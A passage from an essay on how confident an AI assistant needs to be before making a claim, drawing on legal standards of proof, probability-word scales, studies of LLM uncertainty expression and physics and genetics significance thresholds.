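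*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can avoid these value judgements by claiming less. Researchers with ambiguous data can report a range, run several models, or say what follows if the reader accepts a certain error rate. If the evidence is weaker, they can say only that an outcome is possible, or that they don't know. Betz thinks they should keep weakening the claim until it is as secure as "coal burns" or "plutonium is toxic", which governments rely on without hesitation. He wants elected institutions, rather than a few experts, to choose a society's goals, and individuals to make private decisions by their own values. This concern is a good reason for caution about AI assistants too, since a company that sets thresholds for millions of people is deciding which risks they may run.

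In a 2009 book, Douglas had already objected that scientists must still judge whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz answers that a complete admission of ignorance is itself very well supported. This seems right, but the most secure statements are often useless. An assistant could be practically certain that a child's dose of a syrup lies between 0.5 and 50 millilitres, but no parent could act on that. Narrowing the range to 4–6 millilitres brings back a real chance of error. How much risk to accept for a usable answer depends on what the parent will do with it, so choosing the range still requires a value judgement.

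Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, argues that science advisers can't avoid value judgements, partly because of the form in which they have to report their results. John (2015), in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, similarly objects to Betz's main example, arguing that even the UN's climate panel has to "translate" its claims.

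Advisers also influence which possibilities people consider. A talk at the Australasian Association of Philosophy's 2026 conference used the climate panel's reports to argue that scientists necessarily help select the policies, circumstances and outcomes worth considering. If a parent asks whether the dose is 5 or 10 millilitres, the most important fact may be that two-year-olds shouldn't have the syrup at all. An assistant that gave probabilities only for 5 and 10 would omit that fact.

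### From numbers to words

Both the IPCC and the US intelligence agencies have official scales for putting probabilities into words.

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
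| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a result with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". On the scale American intelligence analysts use, each range starts where the last one ends. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on that scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's.

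With these scales, a value judgement can enter at the last step, when scientists choose which term to use. Suppose climate scientists think the probability of a severe flood is between 85% and 93%. "Likely" is safe but may make the flood sound less probable than it is, while "very likely" may overstate it. Which mistake is worse depends on whether a town would suffer more from building an unnecessary flood wall or from lacking one it needs.

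The words can also leave out information that a reader needs. Someone with an L of 9 needs 90% confidence, but on the American scale "very likely" could mean 82%, which is too low, or 94%, which is enough. If the AI gave a number, the reader could tell which.

The IPCC lets its authors combine a likelihood with a rating on a separate confidence scale. Its 2013 report judged it likely, with medium confidence, that 1983–2012 was the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years. This means the panel put the probability at 66% or more but had only moderate support for that judgement. An assistant could similarly say "85%, but I found this on only one website".

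Readers may still confuse the strength of the evidence with the size of a risk. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gives the example of the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which put processed meat in its top group of carcinogens in 2015. Many people were alarmed because the agency hadn't made clear that the classification concerned whether processed meat can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. The paper also cites evidence that people with poor numeracy often misinterpret numerical probabilities, that readers give the same verbal description widely different meanings, and that even doctors struggle with risk estimates. It therefore seems sensible to give both a verbal description and a numerical probability.

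Models' hedges are also hard to interpret consistently. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, researchers had models write sentences at five levels of confidence, then paid people to rate how confident 10,000 of the sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence. Only about a quarter of the ratings fell within one standard deviation of the average that reliable raters gave for the intended level. Some of the other ratings came from careless workers, including people who gave 100 to a refusal to answer, so the result exaggerates how much attentive readers would disagree. Still, an answer's tone clearly matters. In experiments by Kim and colleagues (2024) and Xu and colleagues (2025), which the paper cites, people adjusted how much they relied on an AI according to how confident it seemed.

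### Do models' words match their confidence?

OpenAI's guidance discourages its models from giving percentages by default, so many users will see words instead. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* compared the two in GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. On difficult factual questions, the confidence its wording conveyed differed from its accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points. Telling it to hedge when uncertain reduced the gap to 34 points, and asking for a number reduced it to 29.

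On two easier sets, the numbers were off from the model's accuracy by 32 and 33 points, while the hedges were off by 21 and 23. But the numbers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.74 and 0.79 compared with 0.60 and 0.67 for the hedges, on a scale where coin-flipping scores 0.5. This makes the numbers more promising, because a developer can correct figures that are consistently too high but can't easily recover a distinction the model failed to make.

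A model's hedges could be useful even if it didn't use them as people do. If a certain model's "perhaps" always meant 90%, users could learn that. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions for this kind of consistency. They estimated a model's confidence in each sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted that sentence, then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a particular hedge.

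The codes worked fairly well within one set of questions but less well when the questions changed. Someone who learned what GPT-5's hedges meant from one set and used them to estimate the model's confidence would be off by an average of 11 points on similar questions and 26 on a different set. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average errors would be 8 and 12 points.

Most models ranked their hedges in roughly the same order from one set to another, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A user can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but should be wary of reading much into the difference between "probably" and "I think".

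These failures could arise because models have poor access to their own confidence. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues removed that difficulty by supplying the probabilities. They gave nine models sets of 100 simulated predictions, on subjects from cancer to restaurant recommendations, and asked them to choose from seven phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input again, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the probabilities. They were even worse at describing how uncertain the predictions were. Supplying the summary figures directly made the models less sensitive to the subject but didn't solve the problem. Most of the models were small, but one was GPT-5.4, a large commercial model.

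This last failure is easy to fix. Ordinary software can look up 85% in a table and print the matching word every time, so a language model doesn't have to choose it. But the software can't correct a bad probability or help if the assistant never gives one, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a finding that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a situation is more severe or the user sounds anxious.

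### When is a probability enough?

A gardener who asks whether there will be frost tonight may need only a probability. The question is clear, forecasters can check their percentages against thousands of past nights, and the gardener knows what the plants are worth.

The parent with the syrup needs more than "5 millilitres, 85%". If the other 15% covers only doses such as 4.5 millilitres, a mistake would probably be harmless, but it might include the possibility that 5 millilitres is ten times too much. The parent can't sensibly decide whether 85% is enough without knowing how the answer could be wrong. If the assistant knows, it should say so, even though the parent asked only for the dose.

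Rounding also needs more care at high probabilities. Rounding 52% to 50% will rarely change anyone's decision, but rounding 98% to 100% hides a one-in-fifty chance of error, which matters to anyone who needs to be 99% sure. So an assistant that rounds to the nearest five points is precise enough for most film trivia but not for medicine.

The assistant must also decide which possibilities to mention. Suppose reading a warning takes time and attention worth 0.1 points to the user. If a warning about a fatal drug interaction would prevent a 100-point loss when the interaction is real, it is worth giving at any probability above 0.1%. A warning about slight drowsiness that would prevent only a 0.2-point loss is worth giving above 50%. Higher stakes raise the confidence needed to state a dose without a caveat, but they lower the probability at which a danger is worth mentioning. An assistant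 that waited until it was 95% sure of a dangerous interaction before mentioning it would leave out most of the warnings that users need.

Accusations are different, because merely mentioning one can harm the person accused. If an assistant tells a curious neighbour there is a 30% chance Dr Marsh gave a patient ten times the normal dose, the neighbour may repeat the claim without the probability. The neighbour also has little reason to consider the harm to Dr Marsh when deciding how much confidence is enough. The assistant's developer should therefore set a minimum confidence for raising such an accusation at all, rather than leave that decision to the user.

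## How do courts set different standards of proof?

Courts have long required different levels of confidence for different findings, and judges have had to justify those differences in writing. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court described American law's three main standards of proof as points on a continuum, each dividing the risk of a mistake differently between the two sides.

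| Standard | How sure the court must be | Typical uses | Who bears the risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | Disputes over money | Both sides about equally |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Well above 50%, with no official figure | Confining someone to a mental hospital, ending parental rights, some fraud claims | Mostly the side making the claim |
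| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Close to certain, with no official figure | Criminal charges | Almost entirely the state |

### The reasons for the American standards

The US Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970) concerned a 12-year-old boy who, a New York judge found, had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence in juvenile cases. The judge conceded that the proof might not meet the criminal standard, but still sent the boy to a training school for 18 months, a term that could be extended until he turned 18.

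The Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt for every criminal conviction, and for a finding that a child has done something that would be a crime if an adult did it. A conviction can take away people's liberty and is certain to damage their reputation, and the public needs to trust that courts aren't condemning the innocent. New York's courts had argued that juvenile proceedings were civil and existed to help the child. The majority replied that a civil label and good intentions didn't change what the boy stood to lose. Justice Black dissented because the Constitution lists several rights of the accused and this standard isn't among them.

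Justice Harlan agreed with the majority and added a more general explanation. A court can never be certain what happened in the past, so a standard of proof sets how confident it should be in a given type of case. A higher standard means fewer wrongful convictions but more wrongful acquittals. In a dispute over money, a mistake in the plaintiff's favour is generally no worse than one in the defendant's, so "more likely than not" is enough. In a criminal case, Harlan thought it far worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one.

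*Addington* concerned a man whose mother had asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely to a mental hospital. He admitted being ill but denied being dangerous, and he argued for the criminal standard. The Court chose the middle standard. It worried that under a preponderance standard, a jury might confine someone over a few odd incidents. It rejected proof beyond a reasonable doubt partly because doctors and relatives could notice a wrongful commitment and get it corrected, and partly because a seriously ill person who goes without treatment is also badly off. The Court also doubted that psychiatrists could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was likely to be dangerous.

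Weak evidence isn't normally a good reason for a low threshold, since a claim that nobody can establish may be one that nobody should make. It was a reason for a lower standard in *Addington* because a standard that no one could meet would have left people without care they desperately needed, which in the earlier formula is a serious harm from staying silent.

In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that a state needs at least clear and convincing evidence to end parents' rights to their children permanently. New York had ended a couple's rights to three children after a judge found neglect on a preponderance of the evidence, which is a lower standard. The majority noted that New York required clear and convincing evidence for traffic offences. It reasoned that losing parental rights was irreversible, unlike even deportation, and that the state could outspend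 the parents and, if it lost, try again with better evidence, as it already had with this couple. Wrongly refusing to end parental rights would leave the children in foster care for longer, but the majority considered that less harmful than needlessly destroying a family.

Justice Rehnquist's dissent argued that the Court should judge the procedure as a whole, because lawyers, hearings and other safeguards might make up for a lower standard of proof. The majority answered that those safeguards only bring information before the judge, who still has to know how sure to be. It also refused to let the standard vary from case to case within one kind of proceeding, because both sides must know at the outset how the law divides the risk of error between them.

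The kind of proceeding can matter as much as the loss. In 1983, the US Supreme Court allowed people acquitted by reason of insanity to be confined indefinitely on a preponderance of the evidence. One of its reasons was that the criminal court had already found beyond a reasonable doubt that the person had committed a criminal act, which suggested dangerousness. This is a reason to be more confident that the person is dangerous, which would make any standard easier to meet, but it doesn't explain why the standard should be lower.

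### Kaplan's formula and Blackstone's ratio

Harlan cited a 1968 article by the legal scholar John Kaplan, who had turned the comparison of errors into a formula. A set of lecture notes, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, gives the derivation. Let P be the probability that the defendant is guilty, Dg the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. Acquitting then has an expected harm of P × Dg, and convicting has an expected harm of (1 − P) × Di. The jury should convict when the first is larger, which means:

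P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di)

If a wrongful conviction is L times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is L/(1 + L), the same as for an assistant's claims.

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, Dg/Di is 0.1 and the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 91%. A jury that is 85% sure of guilt should therefore acquit. If a wrongful acquittal counts as 1 unit of harm, convicting has an expected harm of 0.15 × 10, or 1.5, while acquitting has an expected harm of 0.85.

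A 91% threshold doesn't necessarily produce ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction, though many lawyers have assumed it would. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) explains that the ratio also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell them from the innocent. Suppose two courts apply the 91% threshold perfectly. The first tries 1,000 people, each 95% likely to be guilty. It convicts them all, including about 50 who are innocent, and frees nobody who is guilty. The second tries 500 people who are each 99% likely to be guilty and 500 who are each 80% likely. It convicts only the first group, so it punishes about 5 innocent people and frees about 400 guilty ones, a ratio of 80 to 1. Likewise, a developer who sets a 91% threshold for an assistant is deciding how bad a false claim is, and can't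 infer from that number how many false claims users will see.

No American court gives juries a figure like 91%. According to the MIT notes, Kaplan thought that an instruction to convict above 99.5% would sound like permission to convict one innocent person in 200, and that the right figure would vary with the crime and the defendant. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), Tribe argued that mathematical methods were much less useful in trials than their supporters believed and would conflict with other important values. But he thought a lawmaker designing the whole system was more likely to use Kaplan's formula than a jury deciding one case.

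Judges and jurors don't agree on what the standards mean in numbers. Researchers have tried to quantify them since at least 1971, when Rita Simon and Linda Mahan published a comparison of views from "the bench, the jury, and the classroom". *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) cites sources that give a wide range of probabilities for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, all short of certainty. Small differences near certainty matter because a juror who reads the standard as 80% treats a wrongful conviction as four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, while one who reads it as 95% treats it as 19 times as bad.

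The Supreme Court said in *Addington* that it knew of no study comparing how juries apply all three standards, and guessed that people understand the middle one, "clear and convincing evidence", least. But the words have some effect. The New York judge in *Winship* found the boy guilty by a preponderance of the evidence, while accepting that he might not have done so if the standard had been proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

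Letting jurors weigh the consequences of a verdict for themselves is awkward, because someone still has to decide beforehand which consequences they may consider. Kaplan's own position shows this problem. According to the MIT notes, he wanted to tell jurors when a defendant faced a mandatory minimum sentence, because the sentence affects the harm of a wrongful conviction. But he approved of keeping a defendant's criminal record from them, even though it would also affect their calculation, because knowing it might lead them to convict an innocent person.

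### One civil standard in England

English civil courts use a single standard, the balance of probabilities, or preponderance of the evidence. For years, judges disagreed about whether it became stricter for serious allegations. A Law Gazette case report describes a standard that was "flexible in its application", so that graver allegations or consequences required stronger evidence.

In *In re B (Children)* (2008), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, rejected that reading for cases about taking children into care. Baroness Hale held that the standard does not change with the seriousness of the allegation or its consequences. The judge must decide whether the event probably happened, taking into account how likely such events are in general.

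The confusion came partly from Lord Nicholls's remarks in a 1996 case, reproduced in *Evidence allowed*, an online case summary. He said that fraud is usually less likely than negligence, and deliberate injury less likely than accidental injury, so a court needs better evidence to find fraud or deliberate injury. He added that this didn't raise the standard of proof. But serious things aren't always unlikely, and Hale saw "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability".

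The NZ Criminal Law blog (2008) repeats English judges' favourite example, in which someone sees a large animal in a London park and says it was a lioness. A court would want much better evidence that the animal was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian, though either claim need only be more likely than not. The story of the film shot in one day likewise needed stronger evidence to meet the same standard.

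English law goes further and keeps the same threshold even when a mistake would be terrible. That makes sense in care cases, where a court may either break up a safe family or leave a child with an abuser. When the two errors are about equally bad, Kaplan's formula gives a threshold of 50%. *Santosky* is consistent with the formula because the New York children were already in foster care and would have stayed there if the state had lost, so wrongly refusing to end the parents' rights would have been much less harmful than wrongly ending them.

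The single standard has an odd consequence. *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (Family Law, 2008) reports that only a proven past event can establish that a child is likely to come to harm. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 45% chance that a man abused his older stepdaughter, and must decide whether her younger sister is in danger. Most people would find that chance alarming, but the judge must proceed as if the abuse had not occurred, because Lord Hoffmann held that the law is binary, with no room for a finding that something might have happened. An AI assistant has no reason to copy this rule, and can tell a worried relative that the danger is uncertain but serious enough to report.

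### Arguing over the category

If each category of finding has its own standard of proof, people will argue about which category a finding belongs to. Inquests in England and Wales establish how someone died, and nobody is on trial. Yet coroners traditionally applied the criminal standard to findings of suicide and unlawful killing, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Maughan* (2020) explains. When they had no direct evidence that a person intended to die, they could return an open verdict, which is a form of abstention.

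In *R (on the application of Maughan)* (2020), Thomas Maughan challenged an inquest's finding, made on the balance of probabilities, that a member of his family had killed himself. He argued before the UK Supreme Court that the inquest should have used the criminal standard. The court also had to consider whether a coroner needed the same degree of proof to record the single word "suicide" as to describe the death in a short narrative. Jones (2020), in *Case Comment*, reports that Maughan lost by three votes to two. The majority held that the balance of probabilities applies to every finding at an inquest. Dolan (2020), in *Probably unlawful killing*, notes the irony that the family tried to raise the standard for suicide, but the case lowered it for unlawful killing as well.

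One of the Court's reasons, according to Browne Jacobson's *Supreme Court confirms the standard of proof for suicide AND unlawful killing* (2020), was a fear that the criminal standard led coroners to record too few suicides, so that society failed to learn from them. If coroners examined ten deaths, each with an 80% chance of being suicide, they would probably record no suicides under the criminal standard and ten under the civil standard. The most likely true number is eight. The civil count is closer, but adding up the probabilities would give a better estimate than either standard.

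Good statistics benefit the public, while a mistaken finding of suicide may hurt the family, and a mistaken finding of unlawful killing may hurt a hospital or prison officer. An inquest can't convict anyone, but readers may easily work out who is meant. A finding of unlawful killing can therefore be described as a contribution to public health or as something close to an accusation, and which description the judges chose helped to settle how much proof they required.

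### Kaplow's objection

Kaplow argues that courts should choose a standard of proof by asking how it will affect everyone's behaviour, whereas they usually ask how likely it is that this defendant did it and how bad each mistake would be. A low standard deters more harmful acts, because people who commit them expect to lose in court. It also discourages useful acts that might look harmful, as when a surgeon refuses risky patients for fear of being sued. The evidence required could be quite weak where harmful acts are disastrous and easily deterred, and few innocent people would change their behaviour. It should be very strong where the law can barely deter a minor harm but may discourage many people from doing something useful.

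He also disputes the argument that criminal cases need more proof because more is at stake. High stakes make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals worse, and only the ratio of the two harms affects the threshold. A stricter standard can also increase the number of wrongful convictions. Suppose 1,000 burglaries a year bring 1,000 innocent suspects to trial, and juries convict 2% of them, or 20 people. A stricter standard halves that rate, but it also emboldens burglars, who now commit 3,000 burglaries a year. Those bring 3,000 innocent suspects to trial, and juries convict 30 of them.

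These numbers are invented, and Kaplow accepts that the evidence needed to set real standards this way isn't readily available. Someone accused of burglary could also fairly object on moral grounds if a court justified a weaker standard of proof by its effect on burglars in general. But Kaplow is right that a formula for one decision can leave out what happens when everyone knows the rule. He also points out that countries in the civil-law tradition, which includes most of continental Europe, don't clearly distinguish between criminal and other standards of proof, so the American arrangement is not inevitable.

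Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct, such as whether to approve a drug, as a separate case. In these cases, an official should weigh each outcome's benefits and harms by its probability, much as a doctor does when choosing a treatment. Most questions to an assistant are like this, because the user is deciding what to do next. How the standard affects people's behaviour matters more for accusations. If an assistant repeated allegations on weak evidence, people with a grudge would have a reason to plant them online, and a surgeon like Dr Marsh might start avoiding difficult patients.

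### Applying legal standards to an assistant

The strongest lesson from the courts is to set the standard before anyone knows whom it will favour. The majority in *Santosky* wanted this for the parties' sake, and this rule would also protect people such as Dr Marsh, who never see the conversation in which an assistant discusses them. Courts also justify each standard by explaining whom a mistake would harm, and a developer could publish the same kind of explanation. A developer can improve on the courts by stating the threshold as a number and testing whether the model's confidence is accurate enough to apply it.

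The courts' actual thresholds are harder to apply to an AI. A civil court has to rule for one side or the other, and according to the MIT notes, refusing to compensate an injured person leaves that person to bear the whole cost. That is why a probability just over 50% can be enough. An assistant that is 55% sure the treasurer took the club's money can stay silent without ruling for either side. It should require far more confidence than a civil court before making the accusation without qualification, especially if the user is merely curious.

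A court also reaches its 55% after both sides have produced witnesses and challenged each other's evidence. The assistant may have read only the accuser's version, without the treasurer's account of the missing receipts. A well-calibrated model would lower its confidence to account for this, but developers will struggle to check its calibration on accusations because nobody knows the truth about many of them.

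In *Addington*, the US Supreme Court accepted less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt for committing someone to a psychiatric hospital, partly because doctors would keep reviewing the patient and could catch a mistake. A person can't appeal a false claim that an AI assistant makes about them. The developer can correct the mistake for future users, but can't retract what earlier users have already repeated to their friends. Claims that are hard to retract should therefore require more confidence than claims that a user can easily check and correct.

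When a court has decided a matter, the assistant can often avoid the problem by reporting the decision and the standard of proof behind it. It may be 99% certain that a civil court found that the treasurer took the money, but only 70% certain that the treasurer took it. Under Blackstone's ratio, a jury that is 85% sure of a man's guilt should acquit him, so his acquittal doesn't show that he is probably innocent. One question in the MIT notes is whether jurors with a reasonable doubt about a defendant would still have one if they were deciding whether to hire her. A school could reasonably turn down an applicant on evidence too weak to convict anyone, and an assistant advising that school shouldn't take "not guilty" to mean that the applicant didn't do it.

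## How do the sciences set different standards of evidence?

American courts have never attached an official number to "beyond a reasonable doubt", but many sciences write their standards as numbers. Mathematicians instead require a proof, however probable a conjecture looks. In much of psychology and medicine, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Particle physicists want a p-value of about 0.0000003 before they announce a discovery, and geneticists who search the whole genome want 0.00000005. A p-value doesn't measure confidence, so 0.05 doesn't mean "95% sure". The gap between these thresholds also doesn't by itself show that physicists are far more cautious than psychologists, because part of it comes from how many things each field tests at once.

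### What a p-value measures

To calculate a p-value, researchers assume that there is no real effect (the null hypothesis). The p-value is the probability, on that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one they got. Suppose someone takes a coin from a shop till, tosses it five times to see whether it favours heads, and gets five heads. A fair coin does this once in 32 tries, so the p-value is about 0.03 and the result is "significant". Nobody should be 97% sure that the coin is biased, because biased coins are very rare in tills. If a magician had supplied the coin, the p-value would be the same, but bias would be much more likely.

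Physicists express p-values in sigmas. One sigma is the typical size of a random fluctuation, and a five-sigma result is five times that far from what they would expect if there were nothing new to find. *Higgs in a box* (2022), an account of the discovery of the Higgs boson, gives a 1 in 3.5 million chance that fluctuations alone would produce a signal that strong. It also warns that this figure is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

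*Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) uses an example to show that a p-value can be tiny even when the data favor the null hypothesis over the alternative. Suppose an experiment should record 1 event if a new particle doesn't exist and 10 if it does, and it records 10. The p-value is about 1 in 9 million, and the particle is clearly the better explanation. Now suppose the experiment runs ten times as long, so it should record 10 events without the particle and 100 with it, and it records 31. The p-value is slightly smaller than before. But although 31 events are very unlikely without the particle, they are over 100 million times less likely with it.

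### How many tests?

| Field | Usual threshold for p | Chance of so extreme a result if there is no effect | Tests the threshold allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much of psychology and medicine | 0.05 | 1 in 20 | 1 |
| Particle physics | 3 × 10⁻⁷ (five sigma) | 1 in 3.5 million | No fixed number |
| Genome-wide studies | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 20 million | About 1 million |

A genome-wide association study compares people's DNA at a huge number of points to find variants associated with a disease. If it tested a million irrelevant variants at a threshold of 0.05, about 50,000 would look significant. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole study to about 5%. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits this threshold to Risch and Merikangas. The threshold for each variant is about six times as strict as the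 physicists' threshold, but the risk of a false alarm across the whole study is the same as the risk a psychologist accepts for a single test.

The figure of one million independent tests is a convention. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so tests of two neighbours are not fully independent. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* estimated that its 7.5 million variants were equivalent to 431,896 independent tests, and set its threshold at 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, used British patients' DNA to estimate a threshold of about 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ for the white population of the UK.

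Physicists call their version of the problem the look-elsewhere effect. If they don't know a particle's mass, they search a range of masses for a bump in the data, and a wide enough search will find some bumps by chance. According to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013), five sigma began mainly as a rough allowance for this effect. The paper quotes earlier advice that theorists should wait for nearly five sigma, and that a smaller bump is only a reason to repeat the experiment. But the number of tests can't explain the whole difference between physics and psychology. At the five-sigma threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷, a search would need to cover about 170,000 separate places to have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and some physics experiments measure a single quantity.

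### Should every discovery in physics need five sigma?

Lyons gives three other reasons for the high standard. Many three- and four-sigma effects have disappeared when more data came in. Physicists also want strong evidence before they give up a well-tested theory. Finally, they can't always be sure how large their systematic errors are. A systematic error, such as one caused by a badly set clock, pushes every measurement the same way, so it doesn't average out as data accumulate. If such errors dominate an experiment and are twice as large as the team thinks, its five-sigma result is really only 2.5 sigma, and the true p-value is about 20,000 times the reported one.

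All of these problems are worse in some searches than in others, which Lyons considers a good reason not to require five sigma every time. He suggests a graded scale, from which these are some of the entries:

| Search | Surprise | Impact | Look-elsewhere effect | Systematic errors | Suggested sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | No | Low | No | No | 3 |
| Unexpected magnetism of the muon | Yes | High | No | Yes | 4 |
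| Higgs boson | Medium | Very high | Mass unknown | Medium | 5 |
| Gravitational waves | No | High | Enormous | Yes | 7 |
| Supersymmetric particles | Yes | Very high | Very large | Yes | 7 |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | Enormous | No | Yes | More than 8 |

Claiming to have detected single top quarks requires only three-sigma evidence, because the standard theory predicted them and physicists already knew the top quark's mass. Gravitational waves wouldn't have been surprising either, but they could arrive at any time and in many forms, so claiming to have detected them requires stronger evidence.

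Lyons offered these numbers to start a discussion, and they don't follow from a formula. He suggests five sigma for a Higgs boson with an unexpected spin and four for the muon, although he rates the two alike for surprise and impact and seems at least as worried about systematic errors in the muon experiment. He also considers dropping the threshold and just reporting the p-values, so that nobody would make much of the difference between 4.9 and 5.0 sigma, but he doubts that physicists would accept this.

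Lyons's scale combines surprise, which depends on the claim's prior probability, with impact, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. A p-value leaves out the prior, so requiring a higher sigma for a surprising claim doesn't count the surprise twice. Raising an assistant's required confidence would, because that confidence already takes the prior into account.

### The same evidence for ordinary and extraordinary claims

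To convert a p-value into the probability that an effect is real, you need a prior and a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if the effect is real than if it isn't. In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) calculate that, under reasonable assumptions, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only about 2.5 to 3.4, and a p-value of 0.005 to about 14 to 26. Two of their formulas give a Bayes factor of roughly 100,000 for a five-sigma result.

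The table applies a Bayes factor of 3, 20 or 100,000 to three claims. The first, with an invented prior of 50%, is that a painkiller which relieves headaches also relieves toothache. The second is a typical new hypothesis in psychology, for which Benjamin and colleagues cite prior odds of about 1 to 10. The third, with an invented prior of one in a million, is that some people can foresee the future.

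| Claim | Prior probability | After p = 0.05 | After p = 0.005 | After five sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The painkiller relieves toothache | 50% | 75% | 95% | 99.999% |
| A typical hypothesis in psychology | 9% | 23% | 67% | 99.99% |
| Some people can foresee the future | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.002% | 9% |

The evidence that makes the painkiller claim 95% probable gives the foresight claim a probability of only about 1 in 50,000. To reach 95%, the three claims need Bayes factors of 19, 190 and 19 million. This supports the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, at least for improbable claims. Lyons endorses the maxim, and *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* objects that a single five-sigma rule violates it.

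Ordinary experiments can still provide enough evidence. If the prior probability of foresight is one in a million, six independent experiments with a Bayes factor of 20 each would have a combined factor of 64 million and make foresight more than 98% probable, as long as nobody had hidden any failures. Anyone who uses that prior also has to defend it, because otherwise people could dismiss any unwelcome finding by calling it extraordinary.

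### The neutrinos that seemed to beat light

These calculations assume that only chance could produce a false result. In September 2011, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) that neutrinos seemed to have travelled faster than light. The neutrinos, sent from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, appeared to reach the detector in Italy, 730 kilometres away, 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The researchers estimated a random error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4, which together made this a six-sigma result. Taken at face value, six sigma has a Bayes factor of roughly 20 million, enough to make a one-in-a-million claim about 95% probable.

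The main cause was a badly connected cable, which delayed the time signal to OPERA's master clock by about 73 nanoseconds. The team had allowed for an error of 1 nanosecond in that cable. After they corrected for the delay, and for a clock fault that had the opposite effect, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early with a random error of 7.4 nanoseconds, which is consistent with the speed of light.

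More data from the same equipment wouldn't have exposed the fault. With an unlimited number of neutrinos, the random error would have shrunk to nothing, and the 60.7-nanosecond discrepancy would have been 8.2 times the remaining error of 7.4 nanoseconds. The wrong result would have passed even the level that Lyons suggests for neutrinos faster than light. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* records that the team repeated the measurement in late 2011 with much shorter pulses and got the same answer. This ruled out one possible error, but the cable was still loose. ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, then measured just seven neutrinos and found that they had travelled at the speed of light. By June 2012, four experiments, including OPERA, agreed that neutrinos travel at that speed.

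The possibility of a hidden fault limits how much any one experiment can prove. Suppose there was a 1% chance that a fault would make neutrinos look this fast. The result is then at most 100 times as likely if they really are this fast as if they aren't, however many sigmas it has. That would raise a claim's probability from 50% to 99%, but from one in a million to only one in 10,000. Four experiments with the same result and unrelated equipment would raise the one-in-a-million claim to 99%.

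Lyons passes on a useful check from the physicist Bob Cousins, which is to ask how much larger the systematic errors would have to be to bring a result down to five sigma, and whether errors that large are plausible. For OPERA's result, the systematic error would only have had to grow from 7.4 to about 10 nanoseconds.

OPERA's physicists reported the anomaly well. They published the measurement, declined to interpret it and asked others to check it. An AI assistant answering questions that week could have said without hedging that OPERA had reported neutrinos arriving sooner than light would have, while saying that neutrinos very probably don't travel faster than light.

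### Should the common threshold be 0.005?

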